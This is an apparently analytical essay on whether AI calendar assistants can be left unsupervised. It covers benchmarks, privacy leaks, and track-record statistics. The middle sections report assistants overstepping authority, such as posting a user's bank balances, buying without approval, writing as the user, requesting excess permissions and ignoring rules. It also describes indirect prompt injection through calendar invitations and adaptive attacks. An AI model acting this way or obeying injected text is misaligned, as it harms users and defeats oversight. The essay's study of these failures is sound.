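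The researchers generated 90 of these tasks and made sure each had a solution. They also used a conventional optimisation program, which could see all five calendars, to find the least disruptive schedule, so any disruption beyond that was avoidable. In half the tasks, moving any entry counts as one unit of disruption. In the other half, moving an errand counts as one, two or three units, depending on how much trouble it would cause. Assistants running on different models worked together in each task, so every model's results depend partly on its partners.

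| Model | Meetings placed, equal costs | Avoidable disruption, equal costs | Meetings placed, varied costs | Avoidable disruption, varied costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85% | 0.26 | 84% | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 0.44 | 82% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 0.25 | 79% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 83% | 0.40 | 77% | 1.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.44 | 77% | 0.24 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 93% | 0.40 | 79% | 0.53 |
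| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90% | 0.18 | 84% | 0.38 |

The disruption figures are averages for one person in one task. When the trouble of moving a meeting varied, GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick both scheduled 77% of their meetings, but GPT-5.4 Mini caused about six times as much avoidable disruption, a difference that counting only scheduled meetings would miss. GPT-5.4 Mini seldom told the other assistants how much trouble a move would cause, which may explain part of the difference. How much assistants should reveal to each other is also a question of privacy.

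The disruption figures cover only the meetings that the assistants managed to place. An unplaced meeting displaces nothing, so Llama 4 Maverick's low figure may be partly due to the 23% of meetings it failed to place. In early trials, the models treated costs of one, two and three as much the same, so Zou and colleagues displayed them as 1, 10 and 100.

A simple program with no language model did better than most of these assistants. Each participant's copy sends the organiser's copy a score for how disruptive it would be to use each slot, and the organiser's copy picks the least disruptive one. The program placed every meeting, with avoidable disruption of 0.26 when all items were equally disruptive to move and 0.32 when they varied. But it works only because the benchmark supplies the disruption of moving each item as a number. Helen has no such numbers for her Thursday, and if she did,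 she might not need a language model to do her scheduling. A language model would be most useful to her for estimating those numbers from what it knows about her, and CalBench doesn't test that.

### An attempt to schedule some cycling

One user's experience with a commercial product suggests that assistants may not always manage even the simple steps. *The Sadly Unfulfilled Promise of the Outlook Calendar Agent*, from Office 365 for IT Pros, describes a July 2026 attempt to put eight weeks of indoor cycling into a calendar. The author had used Claude to draw up the plan, then asked the Outlook agent, which Microsoft had introduced in April, to enter the rides.

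The agent could not handle the whole plan. It identified the two rides in the first week, but on the next attempt it booked both for the same time on Friday. It normally asks the user to confirm each entry, but this time it asked only once. Telling it not to double-book made no difference, and it couldn't check the calendar to see what it had done. The author gave up after deciding it would be quicker to ask Claude to write a script to enter the rides.

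Few people would think to tell an assistant that they can't go on two bicycle rides at once, so an assistant has to infer preferences this obvious. In this case, however, the author did state the preference and the agent still got it wrong, so not knowing what the author wanted wasn't the only problem. A single account can't establish how often such failures happen, and Office 365 for IT Pros describes Outlook's AI summaries as generally quite good. But the agent failed the test in step 1, because the author had spent more attention on a routine task than the agent saved.

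### Comparing assistants with real people

CalConflictBench marks one meeting as right in every conflict, although two secretaries who knew James Carter well might disagree about what he would choose. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) collects 541 cases in which a user's records conflict and the request doesn't settle which to follow. The user may behave differently in different settings or repeatedly take up and abandon a habit, or two sources may contradict each other. If Helen would be equally happy to see the client or the colleague first, a test with one right answer would still count one of those choices as a mistake.

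Real people may also be harder to predict than invented ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark leaves out tiredness, stress, tensions between colleagues and sudden urgent work. Helen might postpone meeting her colleague because she has had enough meetings for one day. So it isn't clear whether an error rate measured on invented users is too high or too low for her.

An assistant also has to learn how much a user wants it to decide alone. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) points out that this can differ between a person's work and private life and change over time. Helen might be glad for the assistant to arrange her work meetings without asking, but object if it moved a dinner with friends.

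GPT-5 dates from 2025, and companies have since replaced it and many of the other models in these tests. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but they may be improving more slowly at inferring unstated preferences than at other tasks. Chen and colleagues found that stronger models improved less on their tasks than on coding or mathematics. GPT-5 succeeded in 44% of its attempts at those tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6, released about six months later, succeeded in 50%.

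We also don't know how well a human assistant would do. Li and colleagues argue that human assistants have only incomplete clues to what their employer values and can drift from those values over time, but give no error rate for people. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) comes closer to a comparison, reporting that twenty experts who could use AI agents as tools did significantly better on office tasks than agents working alone. But those tasks weren't about calendars, and the experts were doing the work themselves, whereas Martin has to guess what Helen would do. If he would misjudge a fifth of her difficult conflicts, an assistant with PEARL's error rate would do better.

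Martin has an advantage with the school run because he can see Helen leave at 3:15 every Thursday. An assistant that reads only her calendar needs another way to learn about it. *Fitting the Message to the Moment* (2025), a study of university students, found that a language model sometimes misinterpreted the events in their calendars and couldn't tell stressful ones from unimportant ones without more context. The paper suggests asking people a few specific questions when they are free.

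Another approach is to rehearse. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an assistant for scheduling seminar speakers that first works in a simulation, where no message reaches a real person. In an illustrative example, a user named Lee approves the assistant's plans, reads its draft emails and, when a simulated speaker asks, tells it that speakers may appear by Zoom. He ends up with written policies and a list of situations in which the assistant must stop. The example doesn't measure how many of Lee's preferences the assistant would otherwise have missed. But if Helen rehearsed an ordinary week and saw a meeting appear at half past three on Thursday, she would probably remember to mention the pickup before the assistant booked a real client at that time.

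## Whether an AI assistant keeps to its user's interests and permissions

An assistant could know about the school run and rank the client against the colleague exactly as Helen would, and still be unfit to leave alone, because acting for her involves duties as well as knowledge. Martin, for example, might know her preferences just as well but give every caller whatever time they wanted, or tell the client why she leaves early on Thursdays.

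Four duties matter most when an assistant manages a calendar. It should serve Helen rather than the people she is dealing with. It should reveal only as much about her as the task requires. It should stay within the authority she has given it. And it should take instructions only from people entitled to give them, which usually means Helen alone. A duty here means a standard for the assistant's conduct, regardless of who is to blame when the assistant fails to meet it.

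### Serving the user

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, which Payne and colleagues published in May 2026, tests whether an assistant looks after its user's interests when someone else requests a meeting. The assistant manages one person's calendar for one day, and an AI agent acting for another person asks for a slot. The assistant has a score from 0 to 1 for how much its user likes each slot, and the other agent's preferences are the exact reverse. At least three slots are free in both calendars, but the other agent always opens by requesting a time when the user is busy. The two negotiate for up to ten rounds.

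The main score, called outcome optimality, is the share of the available benefit that the assistant gets for its user. Suppose Helen and the client are both free at nine, eleven and half past four, and Helen rates those times 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. Booking nine scores 1 and half past four scores 0. Eleven scores 0.625, because its rating is five-eighths of the way from her lowest rating to her highest.

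An assistant can also do well by luck, for example by accepting a first offer that happens to be good. A second score, due diligence, therefore compares each of the assistant's moves with what a simple program would have done in the same position. The program checks the calendar, proposes the user's favourite time first, and settles for a less preferred time only when the better options have run out.

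Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models booked nearly every meeting, but their average outcome score was below 0.5. In one negotiation, GPT-4.1 proposed its user's best slot and then conceded early. In another, it accepted the opening request without checking the calendar, which double-booked its user. Telling the models to consult every source and press for the best possible outcome raised GPT-5.4's calendar score by 0.21 but hardly changed GPT-4.1's.

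In this test one side's gain is the other's loss, so 0.5 is an even split, and two assistants negotiating with each other can't both score above it. An average below 0.5 means the models gave the other side more than half of what was at stake, though probably not much more. GPT-4.1 scored at least 0.5 on both measures in 63% of calendar tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 90%. Even if Gemini 3 Flash had scored zero in the other 10%, its average across all calendar tasks would have been at least 0.45.

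Helen might not want a much higher score. She may be glad to give an important client the better slot, and would be annoyed with an assistant that haggled over it. Microsoft acknowledges that its measure treats every counterparty alike, and that pushing a senior executive too hard could damage a relationship. Giving ground is harder to excuse when the models had explicit instructions to get the best outcome they could.

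The same models did far worse when they bought a product for the user. They closed almost every deal, but at or near the highest price the user was willing to pay, so nearly all the benefit went to the seller. Users may not notice such a failure. In Kulkarni's October 2026 article for the Indian newspaper Mint, an insurance broker named Jatin Sandilya says that Muse helped sell his bed and mattress by talking to the buyer without involving him. He knows that they sold, but not whether a firmer seller would have got more. Helen would likewise see a client meeting at half past four in her calendar, but not that her assistant had never proposed the nine o'clock slot.

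Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trace the problem to how companies train general-purpose models. This training makes the models open, agreeable and eager to reach a consensus, which suits a conversation with the user but makes them easy to bargain down. The researchers, who also work at Microsoft, trained a small model on six kinds of negotiation, including the calendar task. After training, the model's first offer was below its target price in 78% of purchases, up from 3% before.

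Across all six kinds of negotiation, the final version averaged 0.627, compared with 0.625 for GPT-4.1 and 0.613 for GPT-5.2. That is impressive for a small model, but it only matches models that already concede too much. What it learned from one kind of negotiation helped with only some of the others, so an assistant that negotiates prices well won't necessarily hold out for a good meeting time.

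Some of the other agents in Microsoft's test tried to manipulate the assistant or get around its safeguards. Apart from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the models rarely refused to deal with these agents in calendar tasks. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash got substantially worse times with them than with honest requesters. Microsoft suggests that bad intentions are harder to detect in a social request than in a sale.

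These tests don't cover conflicts between Helen's interests and those of the company that sells the assistant. An assistant that steered her towards restaurants that paid that company could still get a perfect score for arranging meetings.

### Keeping confidences

An assistant has to reveal some of the times when its user is free to arrange a meeting. *CalBench*, in which five assistants arrange meetings across private calendars, measures how much they reveal beyond this.

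After each meeting, Zou and colleagues asked every assistant how much its view had changed on whether each slot in the others' calendars was taken. They counted only changes towards the truth, scoring the smallest as a third of a slot revealed and the largest possible as one slot. They added up these scores for each task, counting each listener separately, so the same slot could count more than once. They then subtracted five slots to allow for what any negotiation has to reveal.

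The table shows results for tasks in which some errands were more trouble to move than others. Unevenness is the gap between one person's avoidable disruption and the group's average, so it rises whether that person bore too much of the disruption or too little.

| Model | Slots revealed beyond the allowance | Unevenness of the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.49 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.60 | 1.38 |
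| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.21 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.10 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 8.56 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.85 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.27 | 0.96 |

GPT-5.4 Mini revealed little, but its burdens were the most uneven. It proposed times and reported its availability about as often as the other models did, but it mentioned inconvenience or constraints on its own side only 6.3% of the time, compared with 29.2% for the others. This may have hurt the user it was protecting, because the other assistants had little evidence that a move would be a nuisance to that user.

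Zou and colleagues see a tension between privacy and fairness, but among the language models, the evidence for it comes largely from GPT-5.4 Mini. Llama 4 Maverick revealed the least information and spread burdens most evenly, although it also failed to schedule nearly a quarter of its meetings. Among the other five, the two that revealed the most information spread burdens least evenly.

A conventional scheduling program gives clearer evidence that withholding information makes scheduling worse, because the researchers ran it with two different privacy settings. When it shared information freely, it scheduled 99% of meetings, with avoidable disruption of 0.46 per person and unevenness of 0.82. When it guarded privacy closely, it scheduled only 49%, while disruption rose to 2.08 and unevenness to 1.87.

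Often an assistant needs to reveal only that a time is hard to change, not why. "Helen can't easily move anything after 3:15 on Thursday" would let the colleague look for another time without learning about her son. The instructions in *CalBench* allowed assistants to describe a move as difficult, but not to quote its cost as a number or share private details with people outside the meeting.

The assistants rarely revealed the most sensitive details. Many calendar entries had a private description that was not needed for scheduling, such as an intake session at an eating disorder clinic. Zou and colleagues observed no leaks of these descriptions in the main test. In an earlier set of 504 tasks, some of them designed to draw such details out, a keyword search found 35 leaks in 36,858 messages. The assistants more often passed on what they had learned about other people, telling a third party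 about somebody else's costs or errands in about 5% of those messages.

The slot figures probably understate what the assistants revealed, because they depend on the assistants' own reports of what they had learned. A separate model that read the same messages found about two and a half times as much.

Users of real products have no such measure. Kulkarni reports that a user of Instinct, an AI assistant, shared screenshots in which the assistant appeared to describe another person's financial document. Instinct's founder, Noah Shinn, said that the assistant had made the document up, but Mint notes that he didn't explain how he had determined this. On some assistants used through WhatsApp, human staff may write some of the replies, so they may also read what a user confides.

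### Staying within the authority given

An assistant can go beyond what its user wanted for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. If an instruction is ambiguous, the assistant may act on a reading the user didn't intend, and clearer wording or a question would have helped. If permissions are faulty, a restriction the user relied on fails to stop the action, and somebody has to fix the restriction. If the assistant disregards a clear instruction, rewording it may not help.

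Several cases from 2026 show how these causes differ. Three come from a Wall Street Journal report by Katherine Bindley, which Mint carried in October. Another comes from Claire Vo, a podcast host who runs a software company. In January she spent 24 hours testing OpenClaw, which was then called Clawdbot, and discussed the test in the podcast episode *I gave Clawdbot (aka Moltbot) access to my computer, calendar, and emails*. According to the summary in Lenny's Newsletter's *Today on How I AI*, she asked the agent to email her guests about rescheduling, and it wrote to them as Vo instead of as her assistant.

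| What the user had asked for or allowed | What the assistant did | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Mac let an agent read his bank accounts | Posted his balances to his company's Slack chat | Ambiguous instruction and faulty permissions |
| Annica Benning asked for alternatives to a swimsuit she had returned | Bought one with store credit | Faulty permissions |
| Benning asked for help with dinner reservations | Booked a table on a night when it knew she had plans | A mistake within its authority |
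| Vo asked for an email to her guests | Sent it without showing her a draft | Ambiguous instruction |
| Vo gave the agent its own name and email address | Wrote to the guests as Vo | Disregard of an instruction |

Mac, the chief executive of a startup, had set up one Grok Bot agent for his personal finances and another for his work chat. An employee alerted him to a message showing his checking and savings balances, the costs of a building project, and his payments for Netflix and car insurance. The agent had mixed up chat groups with similar names. Mac wrote that it had "handled an ambiguous instruction badly", and he says the Grok Bot team told him they had fixed the problem.

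But the ambiguity explains only why the agent picked the wrong group. Mac had believed his personal and work agents were separate. If they had been, even a very vague instruction couldn't have led the agent to show his staff his balances. The agent had read-only access to his bank, so it couldn't move money, but it could still publish what it read because it could write elsewhere.

Benning's assistant, Instinct, normally sends her a link to approve before it spends money. It sent one for the swimsuit, and she says the purchase went through even though she never approved it. She had thought the approval step covered all spending, but by her account it applied only to credit cards, and she was paying with store credit. A calendar assistant could have a similar gap if it asked before sending an email but not before declining an invitation.

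The dinner is a different kind of failure. Benning had put Instinct in charge of her reservations, so it was allowed to book a table. It had information about her other plans but didn't take them into account. An assistant might do the same with Helen's school run, even after she had mentioned it. Benning then had Instinct cancel the table and ask the restaurant to waive a no-show fee of $50 a head, which it did.

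Vo hadn't told the agent to show her a draft, so sending the email immediately was at worst a poor guess about what she wanted. Writing in her name is harder to explain, because she had explicitly given the agent its own identity. It also misled the guests, who had reason to think Vo had chosen every word. If Helen's assistant did this while negotiating with the client, she could be held to promises she had never read.

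*My 24 Hours with Clawdbot (aka Moltbot)* (Vo, 2026) also describes an assistant requesting more authority than it needed. Vo wanted it to read her calendar, but it also requested permission to view and modify her files, contacts, spreadsheets and email. When she asked whether it needed all of that, the agent acknowledged that it didn't and produced a request limited to reading the calendar. If she had clicked "allow" on the first request, the agent could have edited her files without exceeding its permissions.

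Users don't think to set some limits. Mohammed Sanjeed, an AI consultant in Bengaluru, asked an assistant called Faff to book a courier. Kulkarni reports that the delivery worker then begged him to stop the AI calls, which were coming every minute. Sanjeed presumably hadn't told Faff how often it could call, and few people would. Like the Electric Elves assistant that kept postponing the same meeting, Faff didn't account for the nuisance to others.

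These anecdotes show what can happen but not how often, because reporters look for striking incidents and none of these accounts includes a count of the tasks that went well. Benning herself says that Instinct works perfectly 90% of the time. Details can also change in the retelling. Lenny's Newsletter's *From skeptic to true believer* says that OpenClaw deleted Vo's family calendar the first time she tried it. In Vo's own account, OpenClaw put every event on the wrong day, then recreated some of the entries while she was deleting them. She uninstalled it after the test but later went back to it and had nine agents helping with her work and family life, including the family calendar.

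The earlier *CalBench* tasks give a better idea of how often assistants disregard clear instructions, because the researchers had all the messages. The assistants were told not to quote costs as numbers, but they did so in 797 of the 36,858 messages, or about 2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro sent 712 of those, which would be about one in seven of its messages if the seven models sent roughly equal numbers. Gemini 3 Flash sent 72, Llama 4 Maverick sent 12, and the other four models sent one between them. Some models therefore disregard a plain rule more often than others, and a user might avoid much of the problem by choosing a different model.

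More capable models aren't automatically better at keeping to their users' interests and permissions. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

### Taking instructions only from those entitled to give them

Helen's assistant reads messages from anyone who has her address. The language model receives both her instructions and these messages as text, and it may treat a sentence in an invitation or email as a command. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. By contrast, if a stranger wrote to Martin asking for a copy of Helen's diary, he would know that the letter was not from her and that the stranger had no authority over him.

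An assistant can't ignore every request in a message, because answering requests is much of its job. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of a user who tells an email assistant to reply with whatever information an email asks for. The assistant then has to follow the email's request, but only because the user told it to. Helen's assistant should normally comply when a client writes, "Please send me three times that suit you next week", but not when the client asks in similar words for everything in her calendar that week.

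Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, showed that outsiders could use calendar invitations, emails and shared documents to make Google's Gemini assistants act against their users. The attacks included deleting calendar events, stealing emails and controlling devices in the home. The researchers rated each threat they analysed by its likelihood and potential harm, and classed 73% as posing a high to critical risk. This figure does not measure how often attacks succeed.

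Nassi and colleagues reported the problem to Google before publishing. Google says it responded by asking for confirmation more often before sensitive actions, handling web links more strictly, and adding software that tries to detect hidden instructions. It also says it validated these defences through extensive internal testing. The researchers judged that such measures could reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

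This is encouraging, but a revised rating is a judgement, and outsiders can't check a company's internal tests. Confirmations help only if users notice what is wrong with a request, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment seldom did. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger attacks, adapted to published defences, got past them. So a defence that stops every known attack may still fail against somebody who has studied it. Both papers date from 2025, and companies have since changed their models and defences, so the results don't establish how vulnerable current assistants are.

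The danger may grow as assistants deal more with one another. Microsoft reports that in an earlier test on a social network of AI agents, a single malicious message spread through the network as agents disclosed private data and then passed the message on. Helen's assistant might therefore receive a harmful instruction from the assistant of a colleague she trusts, without the colleague knowing.

An assistant's error rate on ordinary invitations is a poor measure of this risk because an attacker, unlike an honest sender, looks for wording that will make the assistant fail and can keep trying until something works. Helen's assistant could handle a thousand honest invitations correctly and still obey a dishonest one.

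## What a record of good work shows

According to step 7, an assistant that needs constant checking cannot show that it deserves to go unchecked, because a calendar that Helen has corrected doesn't reveal what the assistant would have done alone. But if the software saves each of the assistant's original proposals alongside Helen's decision, she can compare the two and count how often the assistant would have gone wrong.

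### Watching, suggesting and acting

*A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992) describes a program from the MIT Media Lab that builds up this kind of evidence. Kozierok and Maes modelled it on a new secretary, who knows little about an employer at first and takes over more decisions as the employer's habits become familiar.

At first, the user answers every invitation and the program only watches. It stores what the user did along with 32 details about the meeting, anything that clashes with it, and the rest of the user's day and week. When a new invitation arrives, the program finds the five most similar situations in its memory and predicts what the user will do. It also calculates its confidence in the prediction, from 0 to 1.

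The user sets two thresholds for that confidence. Maes and Kozierok's *Learning Interface Agents* calls them "tell-me" and "do-it". Above the tell-me threshold, the program suggests the action it predicts. Above the higher do-it threshold, it acts without asking and adds the action to a report that the user can read later. Each type of action has its own thresholds, so Helen could let the program accept internal meetings at a confidence of 0.7 but require 0.95 before it declined a client meeting. She could also let it act alone only when the meeting was at least a week away, which would give her time to correct a mistake.

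Horvitz's LookOut also had two thresholds, but it compared them with a probability. Kozierok and Maes's confidence score measures only how closely the new case resembles old ones. Suppose Helen accepted four of the five most similar invitations and declined the fifth, and the closest one she accepted is three times as similar as the one she declined. The formula gives a confidence of about 0.92, but that doesn't mean the prediction has a 92% chance of being right. To estimate that chance, Helen has to check how often past predictions with that confidence matched her decisions. Kozierok and Maes intended to give users graphs of this to help them set the thresholds.

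Maes and Kozierok tested the program on an invented research group of a professor, her director and six students. Over a few dozen invitations the predictions improved, and most of the remaining mistakes were low-confidence predictions, so a well-placed do-it threshold would have kept the program from acting on them. They expected real people to be less consistent and the program to learn more slowly from them. The test therefore shows that the method can work, but not that people would set the thresholds sensibly.

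Maes and Kozierok also had a psychological reason for increasing the agent's autonomy gradually. They accepted Ben Shneiderman's argument that a sophisticated agent with full autonomy from the first day would make its user feel out of control. Shneiderman preferred software that people operate directly, and Shneiderman and Maes (1997) later debated whether users would want to depend on agents at all.

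### How many decisions are enough

Suppose the assistant has predicted Helen's answers to 44 ordinary invitations and got every one right. Its error rate may still be above zero. If it gets a share e of its answers wrong, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

When n is large, e is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 44 decisions the bound is 6.8%. On Helen's figures, she does best to leave ordinary invitations unchecked if the error rate is below that. An assistant that erred 6.8% of the time would get 44 decisions in a row right less than once in twenty attempts. At ten invitations a day, Helen could have this evidence within a week.

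When a wrong action would waste an hour, the assistant should act without asking only if its error rate is below about 0.83%, and showing that takes about 360 decisions without an error. At ten each workday, the assistant would need just over seven weeks to build that record. But the decisions that need the longest record are often the least frequent. If Helen sends only three messages a week that matter this much, the record would take 120 weeks.

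A flawless record is also a strict requirement. An assistant that errs 2% of the time is good enough to handle ordinary invitations unsupervised, yet it has only a 41% chance of getting 44 in a row right. Helen can allow for a mistake or two if she collects more decisions, as long as she sets the number in advance rather than stopping when the result looks good.

| Mistakes in the record | Decisions needed to show an error rate below 6.8% | Decisions needed to show an error rate below 0.83% |
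|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 360 |
| 1 | 70 | 570 |
| 2 | 93 | 760 |

Bad assistants can be identified much sooner. One that was wrong 35% of the time, as GPT-5 was about calendar conflicts, would get ten in a row right only about once in 74 attempts.

These figures assume that Helen notices every mistake, which is plausible only while the program just observes her decisions. She then decides before she sees its prediction, so a match means that the program predicted her choice correctly. Once it shows her suggestions, a match may mean only that she clicked "accept". If she caught as few errors as the professional testers in Anthropic's experiment (13.6%), 44 approvals without a correction would be compatible with an error rate of 50%.

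Helen saves no time while the program only watches, because she answers everything herself. But she would have done that anyway, and the software can do the comparing. So she can escape the circle in step 7 by delaying delegation.

The method suits single decisions better than negotiations. Helen can compare the assistant's draft with her own first email to a client, but the client will reply to the email she sends, so she never finds out how the exchange would have gone if the assistant had handled it.

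### When the record stops being a guide

The 3/n rule holds only if future cases resemble past ones, errors are independent, and the system stays the same. Each of these conditions can fail when an assistant manages a calendar.

If one invitation in ten causes a conflict, a run of 44 contains about four conflicts. Four right choices put the upper bound on the error rate for conflicts at 53%, so they are almost no evidence that the assistant handles conflicts well. (The 3/n shortcut doesn't work for numbers this small.) If none of the 44 invitations was for a Thursday afternoon, the record has no bearing on the school run. So Helen should keep a separate count for each kind of decision and give the assistant authority over one kind at a time.

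Rare disasters are harder to deal with. Suppose that one invitation in a thousand leads the assistant to make a mistake that loses Helen a client, and that replacing the client takes her 60 hours. Spread over the thousand invitations, that is 3.6 minutes each, slightly more than the 3.5 minutes that an otherwise perfect assistant would save her. Yet the assistant would have a 70% chance of handling 360 invitations without making the mistake.

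Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the catastrophic harm done by a system that behaves well 99% of the time. They tested 15 models on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 simulated customer-service tasks, running each task five times. In the customer-service tasks, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and serious violations were rare. This is encouraging, but an AI model judged the violations, and 26 tasks are too few to reliably reveal one-in-a-thousand failures.

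The assistant may also change before Helen has enough evidence. Rabanser and colleagues tested models released over about two years, from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to its GPT-5.5. Helen would need slightly longer than that to collect 360 important messages at three a week, and her record would mix results from assistants that no longer exist. Updates usually make a model more accurate, but they can make it worse at something a user depends on. On the general-assistant tasks, some of the newest models were worse than earlier ones at being more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

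Helen could rebuild some of the lost track record by running her old invitations through the new version. She already knows what she decided, so the software could count overnight how often the new version's choices differed from hers. It would have to hide her later decisions from the model, and it couldn't replay a negotiation. The test also wouldn't help if Helen's needs had changed, for example because her son had moved to a school that finishes at four.

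Some changes make the assistant more reliable than its early mistakes suggest. A program that learns from Helen, as Kozierok and Maes's does, should make fewer mistakes in its second month than in its first.

Finally, the assistant may behave differently once nobody is checking. Maes and Kozierok's program learns from an action only after the user has approved it. An assistant that acts alone gets fewer approved examples, and if it learned from its own unreviewed choices, it would repeat any mistake that nobody had corrected. A language model might also behave differently, even without any deceit, when its instructions contain signs that a person will review its work. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording an instruction made many models do worse, so changing "suggest a reply" to "send a reply" could have some effect.

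The remedy is to keep checking a random sample of decisions, without letting the assistant know beforehand which ones. If Helen reviews one in ten ordinary replies after they have gone out, and each review takes two minutes, the checking adds an average of 12 seconds per invitation. In about nine weeks, she would have reviewed 44 unsupervised replies.

Step 7 is therefore wrong about frequent, similar decisions where a mistake does little harm, and those make up much of what reaches Helen's inbox. It is closer to right about rare, serious decisions, because one person is unlikely to see enough of them before the assistant changes.

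### Giving an assistant the same task twice

A record is more useful if the assistant would do the same thing again in the same situation. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks and ran each task ten times per model, 1,140 runs in total. One task was to schedule a half-hour design review with Bob at two o'clock on 2 March. Another was the vaguer "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." The simulated email, calendar and contacts always gave the same response to the same action, so any variation came from the models.

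Yagubyan used two scores to measure how similar the runs were. The first compares which tools the model used and in what order, and is 1 if these were the same in every run. The second is the share of details the model gave those tools, such as a date or the wording of a search, that two runs had in common.

| Type of task | Same tools in the same order | Same details |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 0.91 | 0.77 |
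| Several tools combined | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Finding information | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Calculation | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Ambiguous requests | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| All tasks | 0.87 | 0.69 |

The models were most consistent at scheduling and least consistent with ambiguous requests. Across all tasks, 77% of runs were correct. When a model used mostly the same tools each time, 90% of its runs were correct, compared with 61% when it didn't. Variation in the details, which Yagubyan calls benign, had no clear connection with success.

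That is easier to accept for the wording of a search than for the time of a meeting. Yagubyan's marking scheme checks whether important details fit an expected pattern, so it can catch a meeting on the wrong day, but it can't detect that Helen would have preferred another of her free hours. Yagubyan worked alone and used only three or four tasks of each type, and the models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old. Still, the result for ambiguous requests is a reason for Helen not to conclude much from seeing an assistant handle one well once.

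The 3/n rule still holds for an inconsistent assistant, because the rule is about the average error rate. An assistant that makes mistakes at random will make some of them where Helen can see them. The rule is less reliable for an assistant that gets the same thing wrong every time, because its record looks perfect until that case arises.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) found many errors of this second kind. Mehta gave four models 200 questions that required looking things up, and ran each question ten times. Taking the majority answer from three runs improved accuracy by at most two percentage points, because a model that got a question wrong often got it wrong repeatedly. If Helen's 44 invitations are 11 recurring meetings that each came up four times, she may have only 11 independent pieces of evidence, and the upper bound rises from 6.8% to about 24%.

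Disagreement between runs was a more useful warning. When Mehta counted only the questions on which three runs agreed, leaving out roughly two in five, accuracy rose from between 74% and 82% to about 88% for three of the models. The fourth, Gemini 3 Pro, barely improved.

This matters for the two thresholds because a modern assistant needs some measure of confidence to compare with them. When Mehta asked three models how sure they were, their answers were about as informative as guessing. They gave a wrong answer less confidence than a right one 48% to 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement between runs did better, at 65% to 74%. Rabanser and colleagues tested newer models and found that stated confidence had come closer to actual success rates, but on one of their two sets of tasks it was still no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. So it might be better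 for Helen's assistant to work out its answer three times and ask her whenever the three differ. Even then, answers that are right 88% of the time would fall short of what she needs for ordinary invitations.

### How people extended an assistant's autonomy

The best data on people who give an assistant more freedom over time comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers users of Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026, when the product still asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

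Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude stops or the user steps in.) According to Anthropic, new users approve each action and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. This resembles the progression Kozierok and Maes had in mind. But users corrected Claude or supplied missing technical information in only about a third of interruptions, and in 17% they stepped in because it was slow or doing too much. Even experienced users left more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes.

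Anthropic believes there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months. The growth was steady and did not jump when new models came out, which suggests that users were catching up with what the models could already do. Between August and December, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the staff went from stepping in 5.4 times a session to 3.3. Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. However, that estimate is for a 50% chance of success, in a setting where failure harms nobody. Helen needs an assistant to be right at least 93% of the time before she stops checking.

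The rise in automatic approval is weaker evidence of growing trust than it appears. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise may come from the default setting, which new users have to find and change. The people who reach 750 sessions are also those for whom Claude Code worked well enough to keep using, and anyone who had a bad experience early on has probably stopped. Suppose 20 of 100 new users approve everything automatically. If all 20 keep using the product but only 30 of the other 80 do, automatic approval rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their mind.

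Even if people did come to trust Claude more, Anthropic's data can't show that they were right to. Programmers can at least find out by running the code. Anthropic notes that trust may grow more slowly in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Helen has no such test for whether her assistant has offended a client, and she may not find out for months, if ever.

A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examines what people delegated in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Most of the work of managing a calendar, by contrast, is deciding what to do, such as whether to put the client before the colleague. The programmers' habits therefore offer little support for handing over the decisions Helen would most like to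 be rid of.

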